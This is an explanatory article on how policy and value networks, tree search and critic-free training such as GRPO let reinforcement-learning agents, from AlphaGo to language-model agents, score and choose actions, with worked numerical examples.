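# Policy and value networks as a way to give an AI system drives and let it judge possible actions

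## What are a policy network, a value network and a drive?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, takes actions and learns from a number it receives after each one, which measures how good or bad the result was. Unlike in supervised learning, where a program trains on examples labeled with the right answer, the agent has to find out from its own experience which actions lead to good results, and some of those results come only much later.

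Many agents of this kind contain two neural networks, which are functions whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The policy network, or actor, takes the agent's situation as input and outputs a probability for each available action. The value network, or critic, takes the same input and outputs a single number, a forecast of future reward.

A drive is a source of motivation, such as hunger, thirst or curiosity, whose strength can vary with the condition of the animal or machine that has it. The word comes from psychology, and no part of an ordinary actor or critic is called a drive. But if an agent picks actions that lead to situations its critic scores highly, it behaves somewhat as if it had a drive toward those situations. How close the likeness is depends on several quantities that have exact definitions but that people don't distinguish in everyday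 speech.

### States, actions and rewards

A household robot is carrying a full glass of water from the kitchen to someone in the living room. Its state, s, is the information it has at one moment: where it is, how firmly it is gripping the glass, how much the water is moving and how much battery charge is left. Real sensors miss things, so a real robot works from an estimate of its state. An action, a, is something it can do next, such as keeping its pace or slowing down. The reward, r, is a number it receives after each step. In this example, the designers set the reward to 10 when the glass reaches the person, −5 when the glass breaks, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step.

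Designers usually reward only the outcome they want, not the steps toward it, because rewarding steps can teach the wrong behavior. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. But when only the outcome is rewarded, nearly every step the robot takes earns exactly zero, so the reward doesn't indicate whether the step was good.

What the agent should maximize is therefore the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

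G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a delivery on the third step from now contributes 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 to the return, and a breakage on that step contributes −4.05. Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. It also determines how much later rewards affect learning. A reward delayed by a hundred steps keeps about 37 percent of its weight when γ is 0.99, but almost none when γ is 0.9.

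The policy, π, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. For example, the half-trained robot slows down at the kitchen doorway half the time and keeps its pace the other half.

### Value, action value and advantage

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts there and goes on following its policy:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …, from state s under policy π

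The action value, Q(s, a), is the same expectation with the next action fixed: the agent takes action a now, whatever the policy would have picked, and follows the policy afterwards. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The doorway example illustrates these quantities. If the robot slows down, it reaches the hallway with the water calm, a state of value 6. The step earns no reward, so Q for slowing down is 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If the robot keeps its pace, the glass slips one time in five, which gives a reward of −5 and ends the run. The other four times, the robot reaches the hallway with the water sloshing, a state of value 5. Q for keeping pace is therefore 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.6. The policy chooses each action half the time, so the value of the doorway is the average of the two Q values, 4. Slowing down has an advantage of +1.4 and keeping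 pace has an advantage of −1.4.

If the robot improves so that it slows down eight times in ten, the value of the doorway rises to 0.8 × 5.4 + 0.2 × 2.6 = 4.84, even though the doorway and the rewards are the same. The value of a state therefore depends on the policy as well as the state. A state has a higher value for a more competent agent because that agent will collect more reward from there.

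### How the critic learns

The doorway sums used probabilities that a real robot does not have. Its critic starts with arbitrary forecasts and has only the stream of states and rewards to correct them with. One way to do so, the Monte Carlo method, is to wait until the run is over, add up what came in, and move each forecast toward the total. Temporal-difference learning waits for one step only. It compares the forecast for the state just left with a slightly better-informed one, the reward that arrived plus the discounted forecast for the new state. The gap between them is the temporal-difference error, δ (delta):

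δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the new state. The critic then moves its old forecast a fraction of the way, and that fraction is the learning rate, α (alpha):

new V(s) = V(s) + α·δ

Suppose the critic's forecast for the doorway is 4, and the robot slows down. The reward is 0, the forecast for the calm hallway is 6, the discount is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4, and the new forecast for the doorway is 4 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 4.14. The critic updates its forecast before the robot has delivered anything.

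But 4 was the correct value for a robot that slows down half the time, so this update moved the forecast away from the truth, as single updates can. On another run the robot keeps its pace and the glass slips. The run ends there, so there is no later reward to forecast, and the error is −5 − 4.14 = −9.14, which lowers the forecast to about 3.23. Over many runs the increases and decreases balance around the correct value, and a small learning rate limits the error any one update can add.

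Learning a forecast from another forecast is called bootstrapping. It often works better than waiting for the final outcome, as a small example shows. Suppose the robot's log holds eight runs, with a reward of 1 for delivery, 0 otherwise, and no discounting. One run began in the kitchen, went through the doorway and failed. The other seven began at the doorway, and six of those succeeded. The robot has therefore succeeded in six of eight runs from the doorway, which gives the doorway a value of 0.75. Monte Carlo learning gives the kitchen a value of 0, since the only run from there earned no reward. Temporal-difference learning, repeated over the same log, settles on 0.75 for the kitchen because the kitchen led to the doorway. If the robot's chances from the doorway do not depend on how it got there, 0.75 will forecast the next run from the kitchen better, even though 0 fits the log perfectly.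 A critic can thus come to rate a state highly although no run through that state has ever ended in reward.

Mathematicians have proved that temporal-difference learning reaches the right values for a fixed policy when the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. In a neural network, all the forecasts share weights, and each error changes those weights, so one slip at the kitchen doorway also lowers the forecast for the bathroom doorway. Sharing weights lets a critic score states it has never met, but it also removes the guarantee that the values will be right. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on methods that use neural networks, Bista (2026) lists the belief that convergence with tables carries over to networks as one of the field's practical pitfalls, and warns that errors can bootstrap into future errors.

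### How the critic trains the actor

The actor is harder to train than the critic. Slowing down at the doorway earned a reward of zero, and keeping pace usually earns zero as well, so the reward for that step doesn't show which action is better. The actor learns from the critic's error instead. When the robot slowed down, the error was +1.4, which is exactly the advantage of slowing down calculated above. In general, if the critic's forecasts are right, the temporal-difference error after an action equals, on average, that action's advantage.

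Actor-critic learning therefore uses one error twice. It corrects the critic's forecast, and it pushes the actor's weights so that the action just taken becomes more probable after a positive error and less probable after a negative one:

new θ = θ + α·δ·∇ ln π(a|s)

Here θ (theta) represents the actor's weights, and the last term is the direction of change in those weights that raises the probability of action a. In the simplest actor, with one adjustable preference score per action and the same learning rate of 0.1, the error of 1.4 raises the probability of slowing down at the doorway from 50 percent to about 53.5 percent. After enough of these updates, the robot slows down there nearly every time.

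Comparing an action's return with the state's value, V, is as important as measuring the return itself. In the calm hallway, almost any action leads to a delivery, so an actor that learned from raw returns would strengthen all of them. Subtracting V from the return leaves only what the action itself added. The critic also has to relearn its forecasts as the policy improves, because the true value of every state changes.

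Once training ends, the actor can control the robot by itself, because the procedure described so far doesn't require the robot to check the critic's output before it moves.

### Inside one trained critic

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, examined how much a critic has to learn to forecast reward well. Their agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights. Each of 22 achievements gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent completes it in a run, and each point of health gained or lost adds or subtracts 0.1. After 10 billion steps of training, the researchers froze the critic, took states from recorded play, changed one feature at a time, and measured how the forecast changed.

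The most telling test involved diamonds, which a player can collect only with an iron pickaxe. A critic that had merely linked diamonds with reward would raise its forecast whenever a diamond appeared. The researchers compared four versions of each state, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe, and excluded states in which the agent already had the materials to make the pickaxe on the spot. The critic gave the version with both the highest forecast in 95.61 percent of cases. The equivalent test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, gave the expected result in 87.67 percent of cases, and the critic scored a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.31 percent. Its forecast also rose more for nearby water when the agent's water and health were low, which at least outwardly resembles thirst.

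The critic's forecast also differed from "value" in the everyday sense. It was high at the start of a run and fell to nearly zero as the agent succeeded, because each completed achievement left one fewer to collect. The agent had no memory, and the critic seems to have used the inventory to gauge progress. Swapping in the inventory from late in a run lowered the forecast in 89.1 percent of the pairs tested.

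This evidence comes from one agent in one small game, and the researchers chose which orderings counted as correct. A correct ordering also doesn't show that the forecasts are the right size. Still, the diamond result is hard to explain unless the critic had learned some of the game's rules, although it was not directly trained to do so.

### Reward, value, drive and utility

Bista lists confusing reward with value first among the pitfalls. Discussions of what an AI system "wants" also tend to mix in drives and utility functions. A drug that someone has never tried illustrates the differences between all four.

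A person who has never taken heroin can know that it would feel extremely good and still feel little pull toward it. The reward is the signal that the drug would set off in the brain, which would be large but has never occurred. Value is the forecast of reward, and a critic that learns from experience has had no experience of heroin that would raise its forecast for taking it. (Whether the person still "values" the drug in some sense is disputed.) If the forecast is 0 before the first dose and the reward is 50, the error is about 50, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the forecast to about 5 in one step.

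The critic's forecast can also differ from the true value, and the true value can have the opposite sign from the immediate reward. Suppose the dose gives a reward of 50 at once and then −2 at every later step, through illness and lost work. With a discount of 0.99, the later losses add up to −198, so the action value of taking the drug is −148. A discount of 0.9 gives later rewards less weight, so the same losses add up to only −18 and the action value is +32.

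A drive pushes a person toward one kind of thing, and its strength changes with the body's condition. A person who has never taken heroin doesn't crave it. In an addict, the craving grows as the last dose wears off and fades after the next. The household robot's nearest equivalent would be a pull toward the charger that strengthens as its battery runs down. Designers can try to produce such a pull through the reward or the critic, but a reward or value isn't a drive just because the agent's training increases it.

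A utility function, a concept from the theory of rational choice, assigns numbers to outcomes so that a better outcome gets a higher number. The person in the example may rank a life free of addiction above any life with it, and that ranking stays the same whether or not the person has the willpower to live by it. A utility function does not depend on a policy, so a careful robot and a clumsy one can both rank the glass delivered above the glass left in the kitchen, and both of those above the glass in pieces, even though their values for the doorway are 4.84 and 4 respectively. Similarly, a diamond in Crafter that is out of reach adds little to the agent's forecast, however highly someone ranks having it.

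In a working system, what an agent's rewards add up to can differ widely from what its designers rank highly. Of the 10,000 runs that Naderi and colleagues recorded, 69.0 percent ended with the agent walking into lava. The discount explains a good part of this. An agent that loses a point of health now and regains it 20 steps later collects −0.1 and then 0.1 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.082, for a net loss. Once the agent has completed the achievements within its reach, staying alive therefore brings a series of small losses, whereas lava ends the run without a penalty. The discounted rewards then add up to more for a quick death than for a long life, a ranking the game's designers presumably never held. Just before the agent entered the lava, the critic's forecast was below zero in 71.84 percent of cases, and food, water or energy was nearly exhausted in 99.2 percent. The forecast was not negative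 in the other 28 percent or so, so discounting may not fully explain the behaviour. But when the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour stopped and the agent did much better at the two hardest achievements.

### Proposing, predicting and scoring

The Crafter agent used its critic during training and its actor to play the game. An agent can also use its critic in each decision, but it then needs a third part, a world model, which predicts an action's results before the agent takes it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) separates the simulator, which represents how the state of the world changes when someone intervenes in it, from the planner, which evaluates possible futures against an objective and selects an action. The AI researcher Yann LeCun describes world models more loosely as a kind of common sense, a collection of models that an agent can use to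 tell what is likely, what is merely plausible and what is impossible.

With a world model, the robot at the doorway can compare its options without risking the glass. The policy proposes two candidate actions, slowing down and keeping pace. The world model predicts that slowing down leads to the calm hallway, and that keeping pace leads to a slopping glass with a one-in-five chance of breaking. The critic scores the hallway states, and the agent adds any predicted reward and applies the discount. The total is 5.4 for slowing down and 2.6 for keeping pace, so the robot slows down.

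Real systems do not always divide so neatly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* cautions that its functions are not isolated modules, and the Crafter critic had learned rules of the game that one would expect to find in a world model. *Position Paper* (2025), which deals with what to expect of general AI agents, goes further. It argues that the world model constantly generates its own predictions and recommendations in light of the agent's internal state, rather than passively storing information for a higher decision-maker to consult. If that is right, motivation has an influence well before anything reaches a critic.

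The proposal still uses the simple division, in which the policy proposes actions, the world model predicts their outcomes, the critic scores those outcomes, and the scores serve as motives. To make the robot care about the glass, the person waiting for it or the robot's own battery, an engineer would try to shape which outcomes the critic scores highly.

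## How do the two networks together choose an action?

The household robot can act on its policy alone, or it can score the predicted result of each candidate action, as it did at the doorway. It can also predict many steps further ahead and search a tree of possible futures. The best-documented programs that search this way are AlphaGo and its successors, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built between 2015 and 2019 to play Go, chess and other games.

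### The policy alone, and one step of lookahead

The robot is in the kitchen with a full glass and a battery that is running down. It can carry the glass quickly, carry it slowly, or go to the charger first. Suppose its policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, perhaps because it learned to carry half-empty glasses. Using the policy alone, the robot carries the glass quickly every time if it always takes the most probable action, or 60% of the time if it samples from the probabilities.

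Suppose instead that the robot looks one step ahead, and its critic scores a delivery as 10, a slow delivery as 8 and a broken glass as −20. The critic also adds five times the change in battery charge, where 1 is a full battery. These numbers are invented, and the penalty for a breakage is much larger than in the doorway example.

| Candidate action | Policy | Predicted result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
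| Carry quickly | 0.6 | 70% delivery, 30% breakage, battery −0.1 | 7.0 − 6.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Carry slowly | 0.3 | 95% delivery, 5% breakage, battery −0.2 | 7.6 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 5.6 |
| Charge | 0.1 | battery +0.6 | 3.0 |

Scoring the consequences ranks carrying slowly first and hurrying last. The policy's weights haven't changed, but the robot now uses the policy's probabilities only to decide which actions to score. It can score all three actions here, but if there were thousands, it would have to leave out the ones with the lowest probabilities. It then couldn't choose any of those, however good their results would be.

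Looking one step ahead can be too little, because the score of 3.0 for charging leaves out that a charged robot can still deliver the glass. If each score counts as the reward for one step and the discount is 0.9, charging first and then carrying slowly scores 3.0 + 0.9 × 5.6 = 8.04, while carrying slowly first and then charging scores 5.6 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 8.3. Carrying slowly first still wins, but its lead shrinks from 2.6 to about 0.3. A perfect critic would have included the later delivery in its score for charging, so one step would have been enough. Real critics make errors, so it often helps to predict more steps and rely less on the critic's estimate of what follows.

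### How a tree search works

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, each trying to control more of the board. A stone may prove useful only a hundred moves later, and no computer can try every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that Go has about 250¹⁵⁰ possible move sequences, compared with 35⁸⁰ for chess. AlphaGo's two networks reduce how many of these sequences the program searches. The value network makes the search shallower, because the program can stop at a position and use the network's forecast instead of playing on to the end. The policy network makes the search narrower, because the program spends most of its time on moves to which the network gives a high probability.

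The method, Monte Carlo tree search, begins with the current position and adds future positions to the tree one at a time. For every move in the tree, the program keeps the number of times the search has gone through it (N), the average result of those visits (Q) and the policy's probability for the move (P). Each round of the search is a simulation, and it has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly picks the move that the selection rule below ranks highest, for both players, until it reaches a position that is new to the tree.
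2. It adds that position, and the policy network assigns a probability to each move available there.
3. The value network forecasts the result of the game from the new position.
4. The program passes the forecast back along the path it took, adds one to each N and updates each Q.

The selection rule picks the action with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s, a))

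where the total counts visits to all the actions in that state. Q favours actions that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for actions that the search has neglected, and the constant c determines how much the bonus counts. The bonus is proportional to the policy's probability. It shrinks when the search tries the action and grows slowly while the search tries others. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026), Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, points out that a program that knew the whole tree would need only Q. The bonus is there because the program has to choose where to look while its Q values are still rough.

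The robot's three actions show how the two parts interact. Probabilities and scores need comparable scales, so suppose the robot rescales the scores to make the lowest 0 and the highest 1. Hurrying then has a Q of 0, charging 0.49 and carrying slowly 1. For simplicity, let c be 1, let every simulation stop after one step, and let the search begin by trying each action once. The bonus for hurrying is then 0.6 × √3 / 2, or 0.52. The three totals are 0.52 for hurrying, 0.58 for charging and 1.26 for carrying slowly, so the search keeps trying carrying slowly until that action has twelve visits. By then the total for hurrying has grown to 1.12, slightly above the 1.09 for carrying slowly, so the search tries hurrying a second time. Hurrying scores 0 again. After 50 visits, the search has tried carrying slowly 45 times, hurrying 4 times and charging once.

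AlphaGo then plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest average value would be riskier, because a rarely visited move can have a high average by luck.

In the robot example, each visit returned a fixed score. A deeper search has to pass each result back through several actions. Suppose a simulation takes two actions and stops in a state with a forecast of 6. The first action earns nothing and the second earns a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9, the result for the second action is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and the result for the first is 0.9 × 6.4 = 5.76. If the first action already had three visits with an average of 5, its new Q is (3 × 5 + 5.76) / 4 = 5.19. Go has no discount and no rewards before the end of the game, so the program passes the forecast back unchanged, except that it reverses the sign at the opponent's moves.

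An action's Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached after that action, including positions that follow replies no sensible opponent would make. Including them has a limited effect, because later simulations mostly follow the best replies and outweigh the early simulations that followed bad ones. With unlimited simulations, the search settles on the best move.

When the number of simulations is limited, a very low policy probability can keep a good action out of the search. An untried action with a P of 0.01 needs 10,000 total visits to the other actions before its bonus reaches 1, and the programs described below usually ran between 50 and 1,600 simulations per move.

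### What each program learned from

Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's policy network to imitate human players. They used 30 million positions from an online Go server, raising the probability the network gave to the human's move in each one, until it could pick the human's move in 57.0 percent of new positions. They then copied the network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and eventually beat the original network in more than 80 percent of games.

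The value network learned to predict who wins when the improved copy of the policy network plays both sides. It was first trained on complete human games, but it memorised them because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on others. The researchers then generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a different game. After training on these, the network's error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on others.

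During a match, AlphaGo evaluated each new position with both the value network and a rollout, in which a much faster but cruder move predictor played the game to its end. Averaging the two results worked best. Using this average, the program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none in October 2015. A larger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

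AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, dispensed with both the human games and the rollouts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used a single network with two outputs, one for the policy and one for the value, and started it from random weights. The program played against itself and ran 1,600 simulations before each move. After the game, every position in it had two training targets: the proportions in which the search had visited the moves (π) and the eventual winner (z, either 1 or −1). Training adjusts the network's probabilities p and its forecast v to reduce

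loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · ln p(a) + a small penalty on large weights

The first term shrinks as the forecast approaches the result, and the second shrinks as the policy approaches the proportions the search found. The robot's 50 visits give targets of 0.08 for hurrying, 0.90 for carrying slowly and 0.02 for charging. The old policy gave these actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes the second term 1.17. If training makes the policy match the targets, the term falls to 0.38, and the robot now carries the glass slowly even without a search. Its next search starts from better probabilities, so it wastes fewer simulations and can produce better targets.

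A search produces a target for every available action in every position, even in a game the program goes on to lose. An ordinary actor learns less from each step because the temporal-difference error covers only the action just taken. The AlphaGo Zero paper claims that the search probabilities usually select much stronger moves than the network does by itself, which is enough for the method to work. The introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast interview goes further and describes the action the search suggests as "strictly better" at every move. The search can also miss good moves that the policy rates too low. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero therefore mixed random noise into the policy's probabilities at the current position, with a weight of one quarter, so that any move might be tried. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

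AlphaZero applied the same procedure to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed the parts that relied on the symmetry of the Go board and let the value output forecast draws. In 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as the first program to be both general and strong, though only the algorithm was general, because each game had its own separately trained network.

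AlphaZero still needed the exact rules of each game to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced the rules inside the search with a learned world model. One part of the model turns recent observations into a hidden state, a large set of numbers. Another predicts the reward and the next hidden state from a hidden state and a candidate action. A third computes a policy and a value from any hidden state. The program can then search as AlphaZero did, with hidden states in place of board positions.

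To train the model, the researchers took stretches of recorded play, fed in the actions the program had taken, and had the model predict five steps ahead. At each step they compared the predicted reward with the reward received, the predicted policy with the proportions from the search at that step, and the predicted value with the return. In board games, the return was the final result. In Atari video games, which can run for half an hour, it was the reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the rest, a form of bootstrapping. The hidden state only has to support correct forecasts of reward, value and policy. It doesn't have to depict the board or the screen, so the model can ignore scenery that has no effect on the score. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and beat the previous best learning program in 42 of 57 Atari games.

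### How much strength the search adds

The AlphaGo Zero paper compares the final network with and without search. The version without search played the move to which the network gave the highest probability, while the others had five seconds per move. The comparison uses Elo ratings, on which a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75 percent of games.

| Player | Search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
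| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to the same network's rating. By the usual Elo formula, the network without search would beat the version with search about once in 200,000 games, although ratings are not reliable over gaps that large. But by 2017 the network without search, using a single pass to choose each move, was nearly as strong as the 2015 AlphaGo, which had searched with 176 graphics processors. Jang says it has always puzzled him that a network of some ten layers can condense a simulation that goes far deeper into the game.

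Search helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. In Go, its play kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari, more simulations raised the average score only slightly, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to acting on the policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate in Atari and that the policy had already learned most of what search could add, but their data don't separate the two explanations.

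Even there, search made a large difference during training. A network of the same size, trained on the game Ms. Pac-Man by a standard method without search, learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Six simulations per move were enough to train an effective policy, although that is too few to try each of the game's eight possible actions once. An agent can therefore learn much of its skill through search during training and hardly need search when it acts.

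These figures are from 2017 and 2019, and the main change since then is that training has become cheaper. By 2020, KataGo, an open-source Go program, had cut the computing needed to train a strong player about fortyfold, and Jang estimates that such a project now costs a few thousand dollars.

### Does AlphaGo maximise expected utility?

An expected-utility maximiser considers the possible outcomes of each action, weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, and takes the action with the highest total. AlphaGo seems to do this. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the value network estimates the average result, and the search looks for the move that leads to the highest average.

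The original AlphaGo's policy network is closer to a set of habits than to a drive. It learned which moves human players tend to make, and its training did not reward winning. Still, the program was much stronger with this network than without it. People have disagreed about why, because if AlphaGo were simply calculating which move has the best consequences, one might expect habits learned from weaker players to be useless or harmful.

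The simplest explanation for using a policy network is that its habits save time. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so scoring each one with the value network takes about 250 passes through a large network. The policy network rates them all in one pass, leaving more time to look further ahead. On this view, AlphaGo is a maximiser that uses the policy network as a shortcut, and with enough computing it could do without it. The selection rule supports this view, because the policy network's influence fades as visits accumulate. The published comparison doesn't settle the question, because it didn't give the version without the policy network the extra computing it would need to catch up.

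Another answer is that the two networks do different jobs. The moves worth examining in the search are not always the ones that look most likely to win. A sacrifice usually loses, but when it works it can decide the game, so a good player checks it. Silver and colleagues found some evidence for this in AlphaGo itself. The policy network trained to imitate human players worked better inside the search than a copy improved by reinforcement learning, even though the copy won more than 80 percent of games between them. They presume that humans consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. If the policy network's only job were to approximate the value network's ranking with less computation, the stronger player should have been the better guide.

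The policy network may also protect the program from the value network's errors. The value network overrates some positions, and a search for the highest forecast will tend to find them. A policy that keeps the search close to moves that strong players make would limit the effect of these errors. This is plausible, but the AlphaGo experiments did not test it.

AlphaGo therefore maximises only approximately, and how closely depends on how long it searches. With one simulation it acts purely on habit, and with unlimited simulations its habits would cease to matter. At the lengths it really used, the policy decided where to look and the predicted results decided what to play. The scores contain habits too, because the value network forecasts the result if both sides go on playing as they did in training, which is not the result of perfect play. And in AlphaGo Zero and its successors the habits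 came from calculation, since the policy learned from earlier searches. (Whether a policy network can also look ahead internally, with no search around it, is a separate question.)

The "utility" in this account also ranks only wins, draws and losses. It gives the same value to winning by half a point as to winning by fifty, and it doesn't cover whether AlphaGo plays on or is switched off.

### Why board games are the easy case

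A Go program can choose from a fixed list of moves. AlphaGo Zero's policy has 362 outputs, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and the rules determine which are legal. In the robot example, a person wrote the list of three actions. A real robot can move at any speed along any path, and it could also put a lid on the glass or ask the person to come to the kitchen. Search can't find an option like using a lid unless someone has included it in the list.

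The rules of Go also serve as an exact world model. The same move in the same position always leads to the same new position, and both players can see the whole board. The program can therefore look 50 moves ahead without prediction errors, and it can practise without risk. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, or about 19 per second. The robot, by contrast, has to estimate how likely the glass is to break, and small errors matter. At a breakage risk of 5 percent, carrying slowly scores 5.6 and charging scores 3.0, but if the true risk is above one in seven, charging is the better choice. MuZero learned its model from experience, but it used 20 billion frames of play to learn Atari, and its predictions can be poor for plans unlike any it has tried. The 2019 version also predicted a single next state for each action, so it could not represent a slip and a safe arrival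 as separate possible outcomes.

Winning is the easiest part to define, but even in Go it took some care. Human players usually stop when they agree on who controls which area, often with stones still on the board that both sides regard as lost. A program in training needs a score that doesn't depend on such an agreement, so AlphaGo Zero used a version of the rules that counts every point mechanically. The reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a program that collects more of it is better at Go.

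The robot's critic used four numbers: 10 for a delivery, 8 for a slow delivery, −20 for a breakage and 5 for the battery. No rule determines these numbers, and changing one can change the decision even when every prediction is correct. For example, if the battery's weight rises above 8.25, charging gets the highest score, and the person in the living room has to wait for the water.

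## Does the method carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by writing text commands or calling tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. At each step, it reads the task and the results so far, then writes a response. The language model is the policy, and each response is an action. The agent has no list of legal moves and no exact rules for predicting what an action will do, and it often receives no reward until the task is over.

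### Actions, consequences and rewards in text

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token sequences, and most commands are longer. No program can score every possible command, so the policy has to supply the candidate actions by writing several responses to the same situation.

The household robot could choose only from a fixed list, whereas a language model can write "put a lid on the glass" without being given that option. But if the policy gives that command a probability of 5 percent, four samples will include it only about 19 percent of the time, and the critic can't choose a command that the policy didn't write.

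The samples also tend to repeat. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in text games. At randomly chosen steps they needed a second, different action, so they sampled the policy up to eight times to find one. In ALFWorld, a game of household chores, all eight samples repeated the original action in 39 to 60 percent of cases. AlphaGo Zero used random noise to widen its search, but random text is rarely a usable command.

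The world model also has to predict consequences in words, which in ALFWorld means predicting the message the game would print after a command. The amount of change in the text is a poor guide to progress. If the task requires a hot mug, opening a cabinet may produce a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating the mug may produce only a brief confirmation. The agent therefore still needs a critic to score the predicted message.

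Gao and colleagues used a version of ALFWorld in which the reward is 1 if the agent completes the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the value of a situation is therefore the probability that the current policy will succeed from there.

### PPO and the value head

Developers usually made the critic for a language model by copying the model and replacing the layer that outputs a probability for every possible next token with a value head, a small layer that outputs one number. The copy receives the same text as the policy and predicts the reward after each token. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method from 2017, uses these predictions to estimate advantages. It also limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved a set proportion in the intended direction, often about 20 percent, moving it further no longer improves the training objective.

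PPO can rely on the critic to a greater or lesser degree. It adds the temporal-difference errors from the current step onwards, with later errors counting for less:

A = δ₁ + λ·δ₂ + λ²·δ₃ + …

Here the discount is 1, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, the advantage is the first error. When λ is 1, the critic's later forecasts cancel out, and the advantage is the final reward minus the forecast made before the step.

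Suppose an agent has to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet. Its critic forecasts a 0.5 chance of success at the start, 0.6 once the agent has found the plate, and 0.7 once it has picked the plate up. The agent then puts the plate away dirty, and the run ends with a reward of 0. The errors for the three actions are +0.1, +0.1 and −0.7. With λ at 0, PPO makes finding and picking up the plate more probable and putting it away dirty less probable. With λ at 1, the advantages are −0.5, −0.6 and −0.7, so PPO makes all three actions less probable. Successful runs will eventually make up for this, but the agent needs more of them. But if the critic's forecasts are wrong, a low λ trains the policy on those mistakes.

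### Why many developers dropped the critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the group's average reward takes the place of the forecast:

A = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four attempts at the plate task succeeds, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in the successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in the other three gets −0.58. If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from those attempts.

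Recent research on training agents mostly uses GRPO, according to *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026). The main reason is that GRPO saves memory by doing without a critic, which is a second full-size network that needs extra memory for each of its weights during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, estimates that removing the critic frees close to half of a run's memory and leaves one less component that can fail independently. The memory savings matter for agents because their tasks produce long texts, which already take up a lot of memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that many of these tasks end in a simple pass or fail, which suits GRPO's comparisons within a group.

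Critics had also performed poorly in some well-known tests, perhaps partly because of the choice of λ. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that DeepSeek's report on R1, the 2025 reasoning model that popularised training without a critic, compared only 0.95 and 1 for long responses. With λ at 0.95, a result that arrives 100 tokens later keeps about 0.6 percent of its weight. Venkatraman and his co-authors tried 0.999888, which keeps about 40 percent over 8,192 tokens, and their agents earned significantly more reward than with λ at 1. Developers who compared only a few widely spaced values could easily have missed this range.

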